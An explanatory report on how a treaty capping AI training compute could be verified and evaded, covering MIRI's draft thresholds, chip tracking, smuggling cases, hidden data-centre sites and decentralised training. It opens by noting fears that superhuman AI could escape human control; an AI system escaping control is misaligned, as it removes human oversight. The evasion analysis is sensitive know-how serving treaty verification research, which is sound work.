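# Enforcing a treaty that limits AI training compute: evasion routes and responses

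## What the treaty would restrict and how compliance would be checked

A treaty on training compute would commit states to cap the computation that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model, and to let one another check compliance. No such treaty exists. Most people who want one fear that AI systems far more capable than humans would escape human control, and they see a limit on training as the most practical way to stop anyone from building such systems too early.

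The most detailed public text of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft with commentary and, unusually for this kind of proposal, specific numbers. It is one advocate's proposal and a strict one, but the numbers make it possible to examine how a determined cheat could evade such a treaty and how an inspector could respond.

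### Training, weights and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training software, not a programmer, sets these weights. It starts with random values. It then gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

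This first and usually largest stage is called pre-training. Post-training is any later training of the same model, including fine-tuning, in which developers use a smaller dataset to change the model's behaviour or skills. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which does not change the weights. The weights are stored as a file, and this matters for enforcement because anyone with a copy can run the model and continue training it.

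The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition, is one FLOP; the rate at which a chip performs them is FLOP/s. (The two look confusingly alike, and they differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour.) A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

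The six is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token of training text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 5.6 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5.6 × 10¹²), or 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model and the text were each a tenth of that size, the total would fall a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only the active weights are counted.

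For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The treaty would limit training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy for a model's abilities because inspectors can measure compute in advance. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit models by what they can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists.

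### Why chips are the point of control

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but hardware is harder to hide and much harder to multiply. Developers train large models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. A leading model needs thousands of these chips, and sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Each chip has a serial number, so a register of them is at least conceivable.

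Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is another bottleneck. Treaty inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle track almost every new chip from the day it was made.

The United States already uses this bottleneck to limit which chips China can buy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Chinese orders for it had been scarce because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he described as "probably many years behind". The case for controlling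 chips depends on the industry's current structure. If China succeeds, inspectors will have a second supply chain to watch, inside a state with the means to keep them out.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty, developers may train with less than 10²² FLOP without notifying anyone. From 10²² FLOP upward, they need approval and must accept monitoring. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which in practice is the cap on pre-training a new model, and sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

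The lower figure exists because of models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recover every copy, so the draft lets people run old models and tries only to stop large modifications. It does this by classing any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

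Before a training run of 10²² FLOP or more, the state must give the inspecting body (the "Coalition Technical Body" in the draft) all the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and the inspecting body can order a pause if the partly trained model shows worrying abilities. The draft allows exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology, and some of these could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

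The inspecting body needs to know where the chips are to check any of this, so a second set of rules covers hardware. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing rate of one H100 chip, which the draft fixes at 990 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Any set of chips that adds up to more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered cluster. States would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and register them, with chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available. They would then update the register at least every 90 days.

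What makes separate chips a "set"? In the original definition there are three ways to qualify. The chips may sit in the same place; the connections between their host machines may add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres; or their owners may have networked them to work on a job together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count. Two such servers would not, since they come to exactly 16. (MIRI has since added a limit on total memory, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, to deal with runs spread over many small sites.)

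Sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns, and very few private individuals have that much. The choice of 16 also follows from how long a cluster that size would need to do anything forbidden. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training, an H100 runs twice as fast as with 16-bit ones, at 1,980 trillion FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach half of that:

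16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Dividing 10²² by this rate gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The other limits scale from there.

| Total training compute | Rule in the draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training begins | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training begins | 2 years |

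The times in the last column double with 16-bit numbers. Switching to the 8-bit format makes an evader's run finish sooner but doesn't lower its operation count under the draft, which uses whichever counting method gives the higher total.

The hardware limit constrains pre-training much more than post-training. Pre-training a forbidden model on the largest cluster that may legally go unregistered would take two years and produce a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Matching the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs on that cluster would take a thousand years. Retraining a downloaded model past the post-training limit would take ten or eleven weeks on hardware that nobody has to declare.

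One can fairly object that the caps are too low, since the strict limit is 500 times below runs that companies have already carried out, and the models from those runs have not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows where the danger starts, that setting a limit too high could be irreversible, and that a given amount of compute produces more capable models every year. For the last point they rely on an estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. If that continued, a 10²⁴ run three years from now would produce what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To give the same assurance, the cluster limit would have to fall over the same period from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one, which would require inspectors to check home computers.

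The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because a fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective if algorithms keep improving. This is easily its most intrusive part, and was included with stated reluctance. A treaty without research restrictions would need a way to tighten its limits, or it would stay useful for only a fairly short time.

### A halt or a slower pace

MIRI wants a halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers know how to build superhuman AI safely. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt, with penalties ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, military force. MIRI acknowledges that the halt would prevent useful AI from being built and end the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

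Other proposals would let development continue but slow it down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for stationing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine equipment much as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. With inspectors in place, governments could choose from a range of policies to slow development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September 2026 summit between the American and Chinese presidents that AI control lacks time and that the two countries could create some. Further proposals would redirect part of companies' computing to other uses.

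A slowdown is less restrictive than a halt, which makes it easier to sign and arguably makes cheating less tempting, since developers who comply can still build the next model eventually. But compliance may be no easier to check. If the treaty allows large training runs under certain conditions, inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, whereas under a halt any large run is a violation.

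In September 2026 the milder idea of slowing AI development briefly had powerful supporters. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A day later, President Trump accepted that there could be "guardrails" but said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a divided Congress and thought serious legislation or global cooperation unlikely before some major incident. Even Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

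Trump then hosted President Xi Jinping for three days in Washington. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) In November, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

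None of this restricts training. MIRI's staff did not expect states to adopt their draft in one step. They outline a path that starts with domestic chip tracking and early research on verification, then adds secure channels between officials, and only then reaches negotiated limits. An incident channel somewhat resembles the secure channels in the middle of that path, but without the chip tracking and verification research that would come first.

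### Six ways of checking

Verification research can begin before states agree on a treaty, and much of it does not depend on which rules they choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, points out that a wide range of possible rules would require inspectors to establish which models, data and code someone actually used. To do this, inspectors must confirm that a party's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden collections of chips.

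Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the chips record traces of what each chip has done, for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, show how much computing a site has done, while separate trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work to see whether it was real.
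4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way, and a reason, to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may bring out inconsistencies in a false account.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with their own human, cyber and signals sources.

The first three layers need equipment on or beside the chips, and the last three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so an evader would have to defeat all six. But they also think evaders could probably get around the equipment until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people are available almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

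Another problem is that Baker and colleagues designed their layers for large operations, by which they mean thousands of chips working for months, while the MIRI draft also bans much smaller ones. On the same assumptions as before, two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft bans all training. A thousand H100s would reach that level in under twelve days. A verification system could therefore meet all of Baker and colleagues' requirements and still miss violations of the treaty that MIRI proposes. It would be much better suited to a looser treaty, with a cap nearer to the current frontier.

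### Who would cheat, and how

How useful each layer of verification is depends on who is trying to evade it. A state is the most capable evader, because it can fund a secret site, order its companies to lie, punish whistleblowers and turn inspectors away. A company has money, chips and expertise, but its government may want to catch it, and its employees can report it. An open network of individuals who pool their computers over the internet has far less hardware and probably no secrecy, but it has no headquarters to inspect or director to question, and its members may live in dozens of countries.

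These evaders could use four methods. The first, which needs the least hardware, is to download a finished model and retrain it outside any supervised facility. The second is to do forbidden work on registered chips, either by disabling the verification equipment or by misreporting what the chips did. The third is decentralised training, which spreads one run over many sites that are each too small to register and links them by ordinary internet connections. The fourth is to keep large numbers of chips off the register, so that no taps, sensors or inspectors monitor them.

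## Finding undeclared AI chips

The inspecting body's first job is to build an inventory of the world's AI chips, and even small gaps in it matter.

### How complete the inventory has to be

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a later Epoch count of 20.2 million, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

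Suppose that 1% of the traced chips, or 157,000 H100-equivalents, disappeared into a secret project. Assume that they run for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) with 8-bit numbers and reach 40% of their top speed:

157,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft bans all training, and twice the largest runs companies have carried out. One percent of the full 20.2 million could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has kept pace, it passed 30 million before December 2026, and a missing 1% could now perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

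These figures assume that the evader has gathered the chips in one place or linked several sites well enough for them to work as one. Chips scattered among thousands of unconnected owners are much less of a threat.

On the same assumptions, 146 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. To rule out any breach of the draft's cap, inspectors would have to account for all but about 146 of 20 million chips, which isn't realistic. They have a better chance of stopping anyone from secretly assembling the roughly 73,000 chips needed to match the largest existing runs in that time. A higher cap would leave inspectors more room for error. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the missing 1% of chips would only just reach after 100 days.

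Sales totals are far too imprecise to reveal a gap of 1%. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the totals include chips that owners have since retired. Inspectors would have to track individual chips by serial number.

### Registration, sales records and transfers

Under the draft, owners of covered clusters must report them to their own government, which passes the register to the inspecting body. This works for owners who are honest or who fear the penalties. To encourage more owners to report, governments could buy the chips, or move them to a monitored site where the owners could keep using them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Scher and colleagues expect such offers to be a large part of the effort to gather chips within each country.

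A government can look for undeclared chips by comparing what owners have declared in the register with the customer lists of Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the companies that build chips into servers. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the same sales records. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government programme will probably have left some trace when it bought its chips.

Most of the world's AI computing power would be quick to find this way. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The remaining 29%, nearly six million H100-equivalents, would be hard to find.

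Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, because these can break the rules fastest. In the schedule that accompanies the draft, authorities begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing clusters between 16 and 100 under monitoring could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, since it gives states 120 days to register all clusters. The delay does little harm for the smallest of these clusters, because 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a cluster of 99 could reach that total in four months.

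Chips that change hands can go missing from records, so the draft requires states to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. The inspecting body must approve each move, and it may send an observer and request records of who held the chips along the way. These rules cover declared chips. To find undeclared chips, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for countries that import more chips than their declared sites need, and having banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. An evader could respond by buying through shell companies, or by using older or locally made chips that attract less attention.

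### What chip smuggling shows

US limits on AI chip sales to China rely on many of the same tools, and the results are not encouraging. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled up to 2025 at between 100,000 and a million H100s. Epoch AI's later estimate is somewhat higher than Grunewald and Fist's but within their range of uncertainty. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal.

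Recent prosecutions give an idea of how people smuggle AI chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues in March 2026 over an alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 they sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia, using forged documents and dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. The same month, authorities arrested three other people over an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million. The three had allegedly certified that the servers were not going to China.

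On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say Shao was acting for Megaspeed, a Singapore company (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). They also allege that the group shipped the real servers to China and then used replicas to pass American inspections (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims, and Liaw is awaiting trial.

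At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy around 80,000 H100s. If the allegations are true, a single smuggling ring moved enough hardware to perform 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the largest training runs so far.

Trade records alone have revealed far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is about half a percent of the value of the alleged Super Micro scheme. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it had only six months of government records and could include only chips named in the documents. C4ADS also puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion and describes the company's ownership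 as opaque.

The Super Micro case shows that treaty inspectors can't rely on counting servers and reading labels, because a replica has labels too. They could instead make a sample of machines perform a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time. Arrests can also come too late to stop a hidden project. The alleged shipments took place in 2024 and 2025, and the first arrests came in March 2026, long after a project that needs 100 days would have finished.

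If China signed the treaty, it would have to register smuggled chips like any others, but these are the easiest chips for a state to leave out. The seller's records show them in another country, and whoever has them can't declare them without admitting to a crime, unless the treaty includes an amnesty.

Smuggling on this scale is a bigger problem for a treaty that bans large training runs than for export controls. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to their American rivals. Export controls can therefore preserve most of the American lead even if many chips are smuggled. The same amount of smuggling could defeat a treaty, because 100,000 chips are enough for a very large training run, however many the other side has.

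### Factories and broken chips

Inspectors can track new chips much more reliably than old ones. The draft treaty would require them to follow each AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared facility. They would also monitor the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If a factory couldn't or wouldn't accept monitoring, it would have to stop making AI chips.

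The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring chip factories. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them. Chips are smaller than missiles, and their function is harder to tell from the outside. But Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip has far more high-bandwidth memory than a phone chip, along with specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so an inspector inside the factory could tell the two apart.

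Inspectors can also use memory to estimate how many chips were made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch calculates the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that a given number of chips requires, and compares the result with estimates of what suppliers produced. Inspectors with access to the factories' books could do this more accurately. If memory makers had shipped much more than the declared chips could contain, some chips would be missing from the declarations. Inspectors would still miss small thefts, because they could not tell them apart from manufacturing waste.

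Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex. They expect hiding a factory to become easier if less advanced chips become good enough for dangerous training, but even then a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

China's existing chip factories are a more immediate problem if inspectors can't enter them. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped chips equal to 132,000 H100s and Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei accounted for about 3% of the total for the five largest sellers. Chinese hardware was still well behind in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus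 2 in Tennessee. These chips would still matter under a treaty, because three months of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as the missing 1%.

Owners could also hide chips by reporting them as broken. An operator of 100,000 chips who falsely wrote off 1% of them each year would have 5,000 hidden chips after five years without buying any. The draft therefore treats every broken, surplus or retired chip as working until the inspecting body has certified its destruction. Inspectors must supervise the destruction, and nobody may sell salvaged parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips to keep them away from shops that could repair them. The rule seems sound, but it would mean a lot of work, since owners will eventually replace the millions of chips now in use. It also wouldn't cover chips that owners scrapped, or said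 they had scrapped, before the treaty began.

### Looking for hidden sites

When the records are incomplete, inspectors can search for the buildings. The table shows how easy Scher and colleagues think sites of different sizes would be to find, and how long each would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with its chips running at half their top 8-bit speed. The power figures for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

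| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power draw | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Easy to find | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably findable | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Difficult, and more so below this size | 117 days |

Satellite images work well for finding large sites because they show the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled units, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary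 air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW limit from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies with better images may be good at finding smaller sites. Satellite monitoring has the advantage of not needing any state's consent.

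Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. A hidden 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of ordinary business customers. A large site could be disguised as an aluminium smelter, desalination plant or cryptocurrency mine, which also use huge amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a data centre. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could also put its chips inside a power station, where the electricity would never reach the public grid.

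All this assumes that the operator isn't trying very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that a thorough search of the records would leave the owners of about a million of the world's chips unknown, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because they consider the images less robust.

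A state might also try to hide chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s under water. Power and cooling would be manageable. At about 35 metres, the depth of existing underwater data centres, even a modest current would spread the heat so widely that satellites would probably not detect it. Microphones would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters, and they would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

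Repairs would be the main obstacle to hiding AI chips on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging or cleaning a cable, which is very hard to do in a sealed capsule underwater. A rich state could instead install many spare parts and connections, at great cost. It would also need pressure-proof hulls from one of a few dozen shipyards, and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Satellites can watch these shipyards and ships. Teague and colleagues therefore expect an evader to prefer land, either in a mine with its own power supply or, more simply, in a building that looks like an ordinary factory or warehouse.

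*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on the chips and their supply chain because searching for buildings is uncertain. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, then install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips might also report their own location. The search for hidden sites would continue, with help from whistleblowers, but the treaty would not depend on it.

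### Whether tracking new chips would be enough

Inspectors could track only new chips, which are much easier to follow than old ones. Sales are growing so fast that chips made before the treaty would soon be a small share of the total, and inspectors could avoid years of searching warehouses and university basements.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems right, because a hidden cluster of 157,000 H100s can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. The draft also lets the coalition's governing council limit chip production, so older chips might remain a large share of the total for longer than they would at present growth rates.

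Owners probably wouldn't hand over old chips voluntarily. Some would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some back. Adding monitoring software to existing chips wouldn't solve this, because owners can refuse to install it and inspectors can't check chips they haven't found.

Tracking new chips would still help over a longer period. If inspectors monitor all production from the start, a hidden stock can grow only through theft or smuggling, and it shrinks as chips fail. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then need to search for existing chips only at the beginning of the treaty. But AI chips last for several years, and Epoch AI thinks that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use. A treaty that tracked only new chips would give a determined evader several years to use the old ones.

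## Estimating what decentralised training could achieve

An evader who can't hide one large data centre could use decentralised training to spread the run over many sites, each too small to require registration. The run would still break the treaty, because the MIRI draft counts chips networked for one job as a single cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of the sites would see only a small, apparently legal set of chips. The size of the threat depends on how good a model the network could train and how much that would cost.

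### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. They usually divide the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model, and give each group a different part of the text. After every batch, each group calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The groups then average their adjustments and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical.

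Each group therefore has to send and receive a number for every weight in the model, after every batch. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, which is fast enough. A home connection is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. If each number takes 32 bits, one exchange would take:

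2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The calculation includes a factor of two because the data has to travel in both directions. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 batches, so the exchanges alone would take around 5,000 years.

### Training separately and averaging later

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in which the sites exchange data much less often. It works in rounds:

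1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how much every weight has changed since the start of the round, and sends these changes to the others.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the model they started from, and begin the next round with the result.

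Douillard and colleagues found that sites could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about ten.

Later methods also make each exchange smaller. A site can send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each. It keeps a record of what it left out and adds this to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each site sent 64 changes out of every 4,096. Each one needed 2 bits for its size and 12 bits to identify the weight it belonged to, instead of 32 bits for a full-precision number:

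(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Each update was about 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one, and the sites trained for 30 batches between exchanges. They therefore sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had sent uncompressed updates after every batch. The same saving would cut the DeepSeek-V3 example from 5,000 years to a little over one year, and a faster connection would shorten it further.

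Sites can also exchange one part of the model while they keep training, so their chips rarely wait. Google's newest version of the method takes this further by letting each site work at its own pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

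Training continued when the team deliberately made whole sites fail, and those sites could rejoin later. The team also mixed chips of different generations in one run without losing quality. Google wants these features for its own data centres, but they would also suit an evader who expected to lose some sites to inspectors and had to use whatever chips were available.

### Why quality falls as sites multiply

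The copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different text. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares training to walking downhill, where lower ground means fewer errors. Two copies may go down parallel valleys with a hill between them. Both have improved, but their average may be on the hill, where it makes more errors than either copy.

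The efficiency loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, experiments have found that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model, but nobody has tested anything close to that many. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models, whose copies tend to stay closer together.

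Small sites also have too little memory to train large models. With basic DiLoCo, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and training needs several times more for working data. A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. A network of such cards could therefore train only very small models, and a small model soon stops benefiting much from more text.

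Splitting the model across machines gets around this problem. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so one machine can hold the first few layers and pass its results to another machine that holds the next few. No machine has to hold the whole model, so consumer cards become usable. But the machines now have to exchange data in both directions for every piece of text, instead of once every few dozen batches. Compression helps here too, as does using a larger model. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the calculations each machine has to do, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

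### What public networks have trained so far

The company Pluralis Research trained a split model in a public run in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, into seven stages and compressed the data sent between them about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, outsiders contributed 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. About 60 of these were active at any one time, alongside 44 machines that Pluralis ran itself. Contributors came and went, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When a large group left at once, training briefly got worse, then recovered without anyone intervening.

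Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. This figure measures speed, not the quality of the model. Avraham and colleagues also compared the model's errors during training with those of a run in a data centre, which did only slightly better. But both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how much compression reduced the model's quality.

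Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to:

6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP on a network made up largely of gaming and workstation cards. That is above the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring, but at the same pace the network would have taken about three and a half years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which training would be banned. All the machines together, including the company's own, had about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Five ordinary servers can hold that many, so an evader with a few million dollars would have little reason to recruit hundreds of strangers.

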